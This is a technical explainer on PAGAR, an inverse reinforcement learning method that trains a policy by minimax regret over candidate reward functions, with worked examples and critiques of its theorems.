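# PAGAR: inverse reinforcement learning for task alignment rather than data alignment

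## How a reward function that fits the demonstrations can fail the task

Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR) is a method for training a machine to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li of Boston University first posted it in 2023 and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a numerical score that the behaviour seems to maximise. IRL methods usually choose the reward function that best fits the recordings and train the machine on it. PAGAR instead keeps a set of plausible reward functions and looks for behaviour that does reasonably well under all of them. This extra work is worthwhile only if the best-fitting reward function can be the wrong one.

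### From demonstrations to a reward function

Reinforcement learning treats the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. These transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A reward function r attaches a number to each action in each state, and the utility of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, where a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that come later:

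U_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Given a reward function r, a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest utility. For a task like driving, though, it is very hard to write a formula for r that rewards good driving and nothing else. Imitation learning starts instead from a set E of expert demonstrations. It can copy the expert's actions directly, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function from E and then train a policy on it, in the hope that the reward will still make sense in situations the demonstrations do not cover.

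The maximum-margin form of IRL picks the reward function under which the expert does best relative to the competition:

J_IRL(r) = U_r(E) − max_π U_r(π)

Here U_r(E) is the average discounted reward along the demonstrations. If the policies being compared include the expert's own, and the demonstrations represent it exactly, J_IRL(r) is at most 0, and it equals 0 when the expert is optimal under r. Maximum-entropy IRL changes the second term to max_π (U_r(π) + H(π)), where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. The entropy bonus makes the best policy unique and allows for an expert who mostly picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones.

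Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, gets its reward from a classifier. A neural network called the discriminator looks at a state and an action and outputs a number D(s, a) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it to minimise

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))]

which pushes D towards 0 on the learner's behaviour and towards 1 on the expert's. The learner then trains on a reward that is high where D is high, and the two take turns until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. What the learner gets paid for is resemblance to the recordings. Whether it reaches the goal never enters the formula.

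### Data alignment and task alignment

*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) calls this kind of fit data alignment. It contrasts this with task alignment, under which every policy that accomplishes the task has higher utility than every policy that does not. The original preprint, *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023), gave a small example of a reward function that is data-aligned but not task-aligned.

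There are two states. In s₀ the agent can stay or leave for s₁, and there is no way back from s₁. An episode lasts five steps and the task is to reach s₁. The single demonstration shows an expert who stays for one step, leaves on the second, and spends the other three in s₁. Suppose there are only two reward functions to choose from, and no discounting:

| | Stay in s₀ | Leave s₀ | Each step in s₁ | Expert's total | Total for always staying | Total for leaving at once | Expert's margin |
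|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| r₂ | 2 | 9 | 1 | 14 | 10 | 13 | 1 |

The expert outscores the best available policy by 1 under both reward functions, which gives IRL no basis for choosing between them. But a learner trained on r₁ will stay in s₀ for the whole episode and fail the task.

The example is somewhat contrived. It only allows policies that do the same thing every time they are in s₀, and the expert can outscore the best of these because it does not follow that restriction. If policies could count steps, the best plan under both reward functions would be to stay four times and leave on the last step, for a total of 17. The margins would become −6 and −3, IRL would pick r₂, and even an agent optimizing r₁ would end up in s₁. The example therefore proves that the failure can happen when the learner's policies are more limited than the expert's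 behaviour, but it does not show how common the failure is.

In the 2023 preprint, a policy either succeeded or failed at a task. A reward function specified the task if high utility meant success and low utility meant failure, with an uncertain range in between. In the NeurIPS paper, Zhou and Li replaced this definition with a set of acceptable policies and an ordering over policies. They also broadened the problem they addressed from ambiguity in the data to any mismatch between the inferred reward and the task.

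### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

In the 2000 paper that formally introduced IRL, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has utility 0, so the margin is 0 and an optimal expert fits the reward perfectly by the maximum-margin standard. The entropy term rules out this solution unless the expert acts at random, but many others remain. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains undetermined about the reward for several kinds of data, even with an infinite amount of it.

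Two kinds of change to the reward function matter most. Potential shaping assigns each state a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so the difference in return between any two policies stays the same. The second kind moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, the reward could be 1 in both cases, or 2 in one and 0 in the other, and an expert who maximises average reward would behave the same way.

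Ambiguity about the reward function does not always ruin the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the inferred reward function puts all policies in the correct order if the expert really follows the maximum-entropy model and the learner has unlimited data and stays in the same environment. The ambiguity is more harmful if the method assumes a perfectly optimal expert. The data can then identify the optimal policies, provided that the expert uses every optimal action some of the time, but outside trivial environments they do not determine the order of the rest. That matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum, and two reward functions can agree on the best policy but rank near-optimal policies differently.

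The guarantee also disappears when the environment changes. Suppose the action with two equally likely outcomes always leads to the second state in a new environment. Its reward there is 1 under one reward function and 0 under the other, and the old demonstrations could not have shown which is right. Skalse and Abate showed that if the dynamics differ in even one state, the demonstrations are consistent with reward functions that are as far apart in the new environment as their measure allows.

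Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how combining demonstrations from several environments narrows the ambiguity about the reward. Two environments can be enough if their dynamics are sufficiently different. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against. Their method requires an expert who is still available and an environment that can be reconfigured. PAGAR is meant for the more common situation where there is one batch of recorded demonstrations and no way to ask for more.

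### Demonstrations from a different environment

Suppose a person demonstrates on one car and the learner has to drive another, which responds differently. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, put a limit on the damage for a maximum-entropy learner and rewards that depend only on the state. Let π₁ be the policy that IRL produces from demonstrations in the learner's own environment, and π₂ the policy it produces from demonstrations in the other one. Under the true reward function, in the learner's environment,

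|U(π₁) − U(π₂)| ≤ γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d measures the mismatch. To get d, take a state and an action, add up the absolute differences between the two environments' next-state probabilities, and use the largest such sum. It runs from 0 to 2. Zhou and Li restate the bound with an extra factor of 2, because they use total variation distance, which is half of d. They also put the expert's policy in place of π₁.

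This bound is often too high to be useful. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, utilities lie between −10 and 10, so no gap can be larger than 20. The bound is 90·d, which exceeds 20 once d is above about 0.22. With γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds the largest possible gap once d is above about 0.02.

A three-state example in the same paper is more convincing because the harm really occurs. From the start state, action a₁ leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and a₂ leads to a bad state that gives −1 on every later step. In the learner's environment a₁ always works, but in the expert's environment it fails with probability ε and leads to the bad state. The expert always chooses a₁, yet a fraction ε of the recordings end up in the bad state. A learner that matches how often the expert visits each state must reproduce these accidental failures by deliberately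 choosing a₂ with probability ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, its utility falls from 9 to 7.2. In general the loss is γ·d/(1 − γ), so it grows in proportion to the mismatch d, but with one factor of 1/(1 − γ) fewer than in the bound.

### Too few demonstrations

Zhou and Li also say they prove that learning from a few representative trajectories can, with high probability, lead to a large regret (shortfall from the best attainable utility). Their proof, given in an appendix as Proposition 3, does not establish this.

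The idea is to treat a shortage of data as a change of dynamics. Count how often each next state follows each action in the recordings, and imagine an environment whose transition probabilities equal those frequencies. The demonstrations are exactly what one would see in that environment, so the bound for mismatched dynamics applies. Writing v for the largest total variation distance between the imagined dynamics and the real ones, and m for the number of state-action pairs in the demonstrations, the proposition is that the gap between the expert and the learned policy is at most

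2 · γ · R_max · v / (1 − γ)², with Prob(v ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

for every ε between a certain minimum and 1.

Both parts of the result are upper bounds. The gap is no larger than some amount, and v probably does not exceed ε. Both would hold even if the gap were zero. The result allows for a large gap when there are few demonstrations, but it doesn't show that one is likely, because that would require a lower bound.

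There is also a problem with the exponent, which is −2mε² in the statement but −2ε²/m in the proof. With the first, the bound on the probability of a large v tightens as data is added, as it should. With the second, it loosens. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, a standard tool for showing that a quantity computed from many samples stays near its average, and gets −2ε²/m by allowing each of the m samples to change v by as much as 1. But once m reaches 3, 2·exp(−2ε²/m) is greater than 1 for every permitted ε. Since a probability is never greater than 1, the bound in the proof gives no information for any realistic set of demonstrations.

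The same step wrongly infers that v averages 0 from the fact that the observed frequencies are unbiased estimates. Because v is a distance, it cannot be negative, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If an action leads to two states with equal probability and the recordings contain it once, the observed frequencies are 1 and 0, and v is at least ½ whichever state was reached.

This means that the evidence for this cause has to come from examples and experiments, but the underlying claim can still be true. Demonstrations barely constrain the reward in places they don't cover, and the two-state example above has only one demonstration.

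### Wrong assumptions about the expert

Every IRL method relies on a behavioural model, a rule connecting what the expert wants to what the expert does. Real people don't exactly fit any of the standard models. Zhou and Li cite Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) on the resulting errors. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how large these errors can get, and their long synthesis from the same year collects the results.

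The assumption that the expert is optimal is the worst, since it tolerates no misspecification. Maximum-entropy models tolerate a wrong guess about how random the expert is, but not a wrong discount factor γ. An arbitrarily small mistake about γ or the dynamics can produce an error of about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two reward functions.

Skalse and Abate's theorems describe worst cases over all possible reward functions, and their main interest is in recovering what a person truly wants. They note that imitation is less demanding, because an inaccurate reward function is fine if it still helps produce the right behaviour. Their theorems therefore give reason to doubt any single inferred reward function, but are weaker evidence that the policy trained on it will fail.

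IRL can fail because its model of the expert has the wrong form, which better parameter estimates will not fix. Standard IRL assumes exponential discounting, with weight γ^t on a reward t steps away. People seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), which can reverse their preferences as time passes. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a gym membership, where the rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefit afterwards, and 0 for going home. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Someone who does not anticipate this change will buy the membership and go home. An IRL algorithm that assumes an optimal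 expert with consistent preferences, and knows that going home is worth nothing, can only conclude that the person does not mind paying for memberships. Skalse and Abate proved that when experts discount non-exponentially, IRL generally cannot infer enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

Villin and colleagues found that their guarantees still hold when the expert departs mildly from the assumed model, with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This need not conflict with Skalse and Abate's negative theorems, which concern the worst-case distance between rescaled reward functions. Villin and colleagues instead measure how much utility the final policy loses, and they assume a reward that is linear in known features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes another approach, working with a set of feasible reward functions rather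 than a single one when no demonstrator is optimal.

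## What makes a reward function aligned with a task

Judging whether a reward function fits a task requires a description of the task that doesn't rely on reward. Zhou and Li take theirs from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). In that paper, Alice has a task in mind and can convey it to Bob, a learning agent, only through a reward function. She might think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from worse to better, or an ordering of trajectories. Just naming the goal is not enough. In a grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, "reach the flag as fast as possible" leaves open whether standing still forever is better than walking into the fire.

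Zhou and Li define a task (Definition 1) as the set Π of policies the learner could end up with, a partial order on Π (partial because it may leave some pairs unranked), and a non-empty set Π_acc of acceptable policies. Every acceptable policy must rank at least as high as every unacceptable one. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where policies are ordered by utility and only the optimal ones are acceptable.

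Definition 2 requires a task-aligned reward function to give every acceptable policy strictly higher utility than every unacceptable one. The acceptable policies don't have to be equally good, and most of them will not be optimal.

### Tasks that no reward function fits

Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no aligned reward function that depends only on the current state and action, the kind PAGAR uses. A few of these tasks are artificial. In one of their examples, one policy is acceptable and another is unacceptable, although the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats such policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes.

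Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent always passes through two rooms, presses a left or right button in each, and has the task of pressing different buttons in the two rooms. The acceptable policies are left-right and right-left, and the unacceptable ones are left-left and right-right. Together, the two policies in each pair press each button once in each room, so the pairs have the same combined utility under any reward function. Therefore, no reward function can give both acceptable policies higher utility than both unacceptable ones.

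This also happens outside hand-built cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states and actions, and in nearly every configuration some of the sets had no matching reward function. A reward function with some memory can help. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that ordinary rewards cannot produce, but that can be produced by reward machines, which track what has already happened.

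PAGAR's guarantees assume that an aligned reward function exists and that the learner's candidates include it. The assumption is stronger when the demonstrations come from a different environment. Abel and colleagues showed that a task can have an aligned reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

### Two thresholds

Take five policies and two new reward functions. P1 is the expert's own policy.

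| Policy | Acceptable? | Utility under r₁ | Utility under r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (expert) | yes | 10 | 10 |
| P2 | yes | 11 | 9 |
| P3 | yes | 8 | 4 |
| P4 | no | 5 | 10.5 |
| P5 | no | 2 | 1 |

Suppose also that, for this task, P1 and P2 rank above P3, P3 above P4, and P4 above P5, with no ranking between P1 and P2.

The acceptance threshold, U̲_r, is the lowest utility of any acceptable policy under r. When a reward function is aligned, the policies at or above its acceptance threshold are exactly the acceptable ones. The threshold under r₁ is 8, and both unacceptable policies score below that, so r₁ is aligned. Under r₂ the threshold is 4, but the unacceptable policy P4 scores 10.5, so r₂ is misaligned.

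The ranking threshold, Ū_r, is the highest policy utility under r that separates the policies consistently with the task. Every policy at or above this level must rank at least as high in the task as every policy below it. Under r₁, a level of 11 fails because P2 is at or above it and P1 is below it, but the task does not rank P2 over P1. A level of 10 works. r may still rank the policies at or above the threshold in the wrong order.

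An aligned reward function's ranking threshold is never below its acceptance threshold, because a line drawn at the acceptance threshold always passes the test. Under r₂, both thresholds are 4.

The ranking threshold depends heavily on whether policies are treated as equally good or left unranked. If P1 and P2 were equally good instead of unranked, the threshold under r₁ would rise to 11. In a task where policies either succeed or fail, treating all successes as equal puts the ranking threshold of an aligned reward function at its maximum utility, while leaving them unranked puts it at the acceptance threshold. A partial order in the strict sense does not allow ties between different policies, but Zhou and Li's reinforcement learning example has them, so it seems best to read the definition as allowing ties.

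Zhou and Li use the ranking threshold to compare reward functions. Policies P1 and P2 reach it under r₁, and P1, P2, P3 and P4 reach it under r₂. Their Proposition 1 applies because the second group contains the first. It implies that r₂, which has the larger group, must fail to correctly order some pair of policies that r₁ orders correctly. Here r₂ wrongly puts P4 above P1. The proposition as written also covers identical groups, but then it is trivially true because the "pair" can be the same policy twice.

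Definition 3 uses the thresholds to set two standards of success. A policy meets weak acceptance if it reaches the acceptance threshold under every aligned reward function in the candidate set, and strong acceptance if it reaches the ranking threshold under all of them. With r₁ as the only aligned candidate, P3 meets the weak standard, and P1 and P2 meet both. Weak acceptance just means that the policy is acceptable, so checking it under a single aligned reward function would be enough if one knew which function was aligned.

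### Demonstrations as weak supervision

IRL has only the expert's utility and the best available utility under each reward function. Maximum-margin IRL selects r₂ because the expert's margin is larger under r₂ (10 − 10.5 = −0.5) than under r₁ (10 − 11 = −1). Training a policy on r₂ then produces P4, which fails the task.

The mistake comes from assuming that no policy can do better than the expert. r₁ loses because P2 scores a full point higher than the expert, but an expert can complete the task without being the best at it. Zhou and Li therefore treat the demonstrations as weak supervision, a machine learning term for labels that narrow down the answer without fully determining it. The expert should do well under the right reward function, but may not do best.

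The PAGAR paper adds that even r_E, the reward function the expert is maximising, may be misaligned with the task. Suppose r_E gives the five policies utilities of 10, 9, 4, 9.5 and 1. The expert's policy is optimal and acceptable, but P4, which is unacceptable, comes second, ahead of two acceptable policies. A learner that recovered r_E perfectly and then trained to within half a point of the optimum could still end up with P4 and fail the task.

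### Counting the policies that match the expert

To turn this into a set of candidates, Zhou and Li first suppose that there are finitely many policies. They count how many do at least as well as the expert, and keep the reward functions for which the count is small:

R_{E,k} = { r : at most k policies π have U_r(π) ≥ U_r(π_E) }

The same count can be made for any policy, not just the expert:

| Policies doing at least as well as | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
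|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under r₁ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| under r₂ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The expert's count is 2 under both reward functions, so R_{E,2} contains both and R_{E,1} contains neither.

In Theorem 1, k is at least as large as the expert's count under some aligned reward function. A policy π* is then acceptable if its count is below |Π_acc|, the number of acceptable policies, under every reward function in R_{E,k}. If k is also below |Π_acc|, at least one such policy exists.

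The set R_{E,k} contains an aligned reward function because of how k was chosen. If π* were unacceptable, every acceptable policy would score higher than π* under that reward function, so the count for π* would be at least |Π_acc|, which contradicts the assumption. The expert shows that a policy satisfying the assumption exists, because its count is at most k under every reward function in R_{E,k}, by the definition of that set, and k is below |Π_acc|.

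In the example, |Π_acc| is 3 and k is 2, so a policy needs a count of 1 or 2 under both reward functions. Only P1 qualifies. The theorem rules out P4 because it does badly under r₁, so we don't need to know that r₂ is misaligned. But the theorem also rules out P2, which is acceptable and beats the expert under the aligned reward function.

P2 would pass if the test also accepted a count of exactly |Π_acc|. Under an aligned reward function, an unacceptable policy ranks below every acceptable one and its count includes itself, so that count is at least |Π_acc| + 1. A count of |Π_acc| therefore still proves that a policy is acceptable. The paper's theorem requires k < |Π_acc|, but the discussion after it recommends k ≤ |Π_acc|, which would be correct under the looser test.

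Zhou and Li make a small error in the same discussion. They write that if r_E is aligned and the expert is optimal only under r_E, the minimal k is 0 and R_{E,0} contains just r_E. But the expert always does at least as well as itself, so the count is at least 1, R_{E,0} is empty, and the smallest usable k is 1. R_{E,1} normally contains more than one reward function, since doubling every reward leaves the count unchanged. The error does not affect the theorem.

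A more serious limitation is that the only policy the theorem guarantees can be found is the expert's own. The theorem does show that searching for a policy that does well across the whole candidate set is a sound way to avoid unacceptable policies. But if the learner's policies cannot reproduce the expert, the existence argument no longer applies.

### From a count to a margin

Counting breaks down when there are infinitely many policies, as with any neural network that outputs continuous probabilities. Zhou and Li replace the count with the IRL objective and a threshold δ:

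R_{E,δ} = { r : J_IRL(r) ≥ δ }

With the maximum-margin objective, this is the set of reward functions under which the best policy beats the expert by at most −δ. (The conference talk slides use ≤ instead of ≥, which would be right if J_IRL were a loss.) The threshold δ cannot exceed δ*, the highest value J_IRL reaches, or the set would be empty. In the example, δ* is −0.5, and setting δ to that value leaves only r₂. Lowering δ to −1 adds r₁.

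Unlike the count, the margin depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward in r₁ changes its margin to −0.5, the same as r₂'s, without changing how it ranks the policies. Any reward function can enter the set for any negative δ if its rewards are scaled down enough, so a value of δ is meaningful only once the scale is fixed. Theorem 1 also does not carry over to R_{E,δ}, for which PAGAR needs separate theorems.

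Earlier work also used sets of reward functions. To address ambiguity about the reward function, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) studied the feasible reward set in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. This set contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. If the expert is optimal, the true reward function is in the set, and the remaining work is to estimate the set accurately and pick a member. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the member picked may still fail in use. In the five-policy example, the feasible set contains neither r₁ nor r₂ because another policy beats the expert under both. PAGAR's set is meant to include an aligned reward function even when the expert is not optimal.

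*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), a later paper on feasible sets, similarly grades reward functions by how far the expert falls short of the optimum. This shortfall is the maximum-margin objective with its sign reversed, so accepting every shortfall up to Δ gives the same set as R_{E,δ} with δ = −Δ. In the paper's example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. The feasible set excludes both, though the first is nearly consistent with the choice.

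Their analysis also covers estimated margins. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the set computed with threshold δ contains everything in the true set for δ + ε and nothing outside the true set for δ − ε. Lazzati and colleagues prove that a learner free to explore can reach this accuracy efficiently, even with very many states, if the dynamics and rewards are linear in known features. Under the same conditions, learning the exact feasible set can require seeing the expert act in every state. This is encouraging for PAGAR, because modest errors in the margins affect only whether reward functions near the threshold are included in the candidate set.

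### Choosing the threshold without knowing the task

The main objection is that a valid k or δ depends on the task, which the learner doesn't know. Theorem 1 requires k to be large enough to admit an aligned reward function but smaller than the number of acceptable policies. In the example, only k = 2 works. Likewise, δ must be low enough to admit an aligned reward function, which here means −1 or below. But a very low δ also admits reward functions under which the expert does badly, and as δ falls further, it becomes impossible for any policy to do well under all of them.

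The demonstrations cannot determine which reward function is aligned with the task. A second task could have the same expert, demonstrations and margins but accept P1, P2 and P4 and reject P3 and P5. For that task, r₂ is aligned and r₁ is not. With δ = −0.5, the learner trains on r₂ alone and arrives at P4, which succeeds in the second task but fails in the first. Training appears perfect in both cases because P4 is the best possible policy under r₂.

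Zhou and Li suggest treating k as adjustable, starting small and "adjusting based on empirical learning outcome". For δ this would mean starting near δ* and working down. The procedure is sensible, but it requires someone to judge whether the outcome was good. That judgment is extra information, though Zhou and Li describe PAGAR as needing nothing beyond what imitation learning normally uses.

How much extra the signal provides depends on its form. If the signal is the true reward, there is little point in imitation. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot and colleagues (2021) complain that most papers in the field tune their settings with the expert's reward function, even though anyone who had that function could train on it directly. Imitation would have just as little point given a full list of the acceptable policies, since Abel and colleagues give an efficient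 algorithm that, in a finite environment, constructs an aligned reward function from such a list if one exists.

Judging whether a finished policy succeeds is much easier than writing a reward function for the task. A person can often see whether a robot opened the door, for example, without being able to write a reward function for opening doors. The most charitable reading of Zhou and Li's proposal, it seems to me, is that it requires only a yes or no on each finished policy. PAGAR would then be a method for learning from demonstrations plus a handful of success checks.

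Checking each value of δ means training another policy and trying it out, which may be unwise with a real car. If the task is to succeed at least 90% of the time, it takes a few hundred trials to distinguish a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time. If every value of δ fails, we can't tell from the checks whether the candidates never included an aligned reward function or the training went wrong.

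A proxy might be able to replace the verdict. Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and found that imitation learning is sensitive to its settings, but that a proxy for the reward is often good enough to choose them. For PAGAR, however, a proxy based on resemblance to the demonstrations would bring back data alignment, and would be least reliable in the cases PAGAR is meant for.

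The other option is to know something about the expert. Lazzati and colleagues assume a known upper limit on how far the expert falls short of optimal under the true reward function. Setting δ to minus that limit guarantees that the true reward function is among the candidates, without testing any trained policy. This choice does not guarantee that the true reward function is aligned, or limit how many misaligned reward functions are also candidates.

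## Training one policy against the least favourable reward function

A set of candidate reward functions is only useful if it leads to one policy. PAGAR chooses that policy by its regret, the utility it gives up by not being the best policy available under a reward function r:

Regret(π, r) = max_π′ U_r(π′) − U_r(π)

The least favourable reward function for π is the candidate with the largest regret. PAGAR looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

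MinimaxRegret(R) = arg min_π max_{r∈R} Regret(π, r)

Zhou and Li train a protagonist, the policy that will eventually do the task, while searching the candidate reward functions for one that gives it a large regret. The best attainable utility under that reward function isn't known in advance, so they train a second policy, the antagonist, on it and use the antagonist's utility in place of the maximum. The protagonist then trains to close the gap between its utility and the antagonist's, and the search resumes. In the five-policy example, P1 has the smallest worst-case regret, 1, compared with 6 for P4, the policy IRL chose.

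### Why regret and not worst-case utility

Choosing the policy whose lowest utility is highest would be simpler, but different reward functions have no common zero point. In the five-policy example, this rule also picks P1. A bonus of 1 per step under r₁ adds 10 to every policy's utility under r₁ when γ = 0.9 and the task never ends. The differences between policies under r₁ stay the same, but P4's lowest utility rises from 5 to 10.5 while P1's stays at 10, so the rule switches to P4 and fails the task.

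Regret avoids this because the constant appears in both terms and cancels. More generally, subtracting any number f(r) from all utilities under r leaves the minimax-regret policy unchanged (Zhou and Li, Lemma 11). Measuring every policy by its margin over the expert therefore gives the same policy.

### From uncertain environments to uncertain rewards

PAGAR takes its protagonist and antagonist from PAIRED, a method for generating training environments that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Suppose an agent has to learn to get through mazes. Placing walls at random rarely produces a real maze, and an adversary rewarded for the agent's low scores will wall off the goal. PAIRED instead rewards the adversary by the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. An impossible maze earns the adversary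 nothing, since both agents fail. The adversary gains only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, and these get harder as the protagonist improves. Protagonists trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random or worst-case ones.

The decision rule is much older. Dennis and colleagues credit minimax regret to Savage and the worst-case rule to Wald. They also cite Regan and Boutilier, who applied minimax regret to uncertain reward functions to decide what to ask users about their preferences.

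In PAIRED, the goal is fixed and the antagonist filters out impossible mazes. In PAGAR, the antagonist gives no protection against misaligned reward functions, because a policy can usually maximise them. The antagonist scores well on such a function by failing the real task, and the protagonist incurs regret for not doing the same. PAGAR's guarantees therefore need a separate premise to limit the damage from wrong reward functions.

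*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) had already pitted a learner against an adversary that chooses the reward. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted average of known features. The learner maximises the smallest value of U_r(π) − U_r(E), so it is measured against the expert rather than the best policy. If the learner can reproduce the expert, it can always achieve a difference of at least 0, so its policy is never worse than the expert's under any candidate reward. It may even do better if every feature is known to be desirable, by collecting more of all of them than the expert did.

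This comparison is awkward for PAGAR because, if the expert is acceptable and one candidate is aligned, doing at least as well as the expert under every candidate is already enough to succeed. Minimax regret doesn't guarantee that the learner will match the expert, since it may give up some utility under the aligned reward function to reduce a larger regret under another candidate. It has an advantage when the learner cannot match the expert, for example because the expert drove a fast car and the learner has a slow one. Under a reward for speed, Syed and Schapire's learner then has a large deficit that no policy can remove, and this deficit may dominate the calculation. Regret measures only the shortfall from the best the slow car can do.

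### An example in numbers

In Zhou and Li's main worked example, the agent's only decision that matters is whether to take action a₁ or a₂ in state s₀. Action a₁ leads to s₆, and a₂ leads to s₂. The path probabilities in the paper imply that from s₂ the agent stays for another step with probability 1/5, moves to s₆ with probability 1/5, and otherwise misses s₆. The task is to visit s₂ and s₆ each with probability at least 0.5 within five steps.

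Let x be the probability of choosing a₂. The agent visits s₂ with probability x. After a₂, it reaches s₆ in time with probability 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 = 0.248, so its overall chance of reaching s₆ is (1 − x) + 0.248x = 1 − 0.752x. It succeeds if x is between 0.5 and about 0.665.

Each candidate reward function puts weight ω on a reward of 1 for every step in s₂, and weight 1 − ω on a reward of 1 for reaching s₆. Maximum-entropy IRL picks ω = 1. The best policy under that reward always chooses a₂, reaches s₆ less than a quarter of the time, and fails the task.

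Zhou and Li present the minimax-regret policy as a curve. The calculation that follows is not theirs, and it ignores entropy and their discount factor of 0.99. An agent that chooses a₂ spends 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 = 1.248 steps in s₂ on average. At ω = 1 the best policy always chooses a₂, so the regret is 1.248(1 − x). At ω = 0 the best policy always chooses a₁, and the regret is 0.752x. No value of ω in between gives a regret above the larger of these two. The worst regret is therefore smallest where they are equal:

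1.248(1 − x) = 0.752x, so x = 0.624

This policy succeeds, but it is not the only optimal policy under any single reward function in the family. Utility changes linearly with x, so the optimum is at x = 0 or x = 1, except at ω = 0.376, where all policies have equal utility.

If the candidate set includes only weights from ω_min to 1, the same calculation gives x = 0.624/(1 − ω_min) when ω_min is below 0.376, and x = 1 otherwise.

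| Candidate set | x | Chance of visiting s₂ | Chance of reaching s₆ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 only | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | fails |
| ω from 0.2 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.41 | fails |
| ω from 0.06 to 1 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.501 | succeeds |
| all ω from 0 to 1 | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.53 | succeeds |

The policy succeeds only if the set of reward functions extends down to about ω = 0.06 and so covers 94% of the family. Zhou and Li found that the threshold δ has to fall from its maximum of about 2.8 to below 1.1 (1.2 in the preprint). The demonstrations then contribute almost nothing, because training against the whole family also works and the whole family can be specified without them. Success depends mostly on the choice of features, which required knowing that s₂ and s₆ were the states that mattered.

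The example also falls outside PAGAR's theorems, which assume that the candidate set contains a reward function aligned with the task. No reward function can be aligned with this task, because under every reward function either always choosing a₁ or always choosing a₂ is optimal, and both of these policies fail. Minimax regret can still succeed, which is encouraging, but the theorems don't explain why.

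### What the guarantees assume

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the minimax-regret policy is acceptable (weak acceptance), and Theorem 3 gives conditions under which it reaches the ranking threshold of every aligned candidate (strong acceptance). Both theorems start from π̂, the policy whose behaviour is closest to the demonstrations.

Let W_E be the distance between π̂'s trajectories and the demonstrations. Zhou and Li use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move the trajectories in one collection to turn it into the other. Let L_r be the Lipschitz constant of r, the most that a trajectory's total reward can change per unit of distance. The regret of π̂ splits into two parts:

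Regret(π̂, r) = [max_π U_r(π) − U_r(E)] + [U_r(E) − U_r(π̂)] ≤ −δ + L_r·W_E

The first bracket is at most −δ by the definition of the candidate set. The second is at most L_r·W_E, because π̂ is within W_E of the demonstrations. So at least one policy has limited regret under every candidate, and the minimax-regret policy's worst regret is no higher than that policy's.

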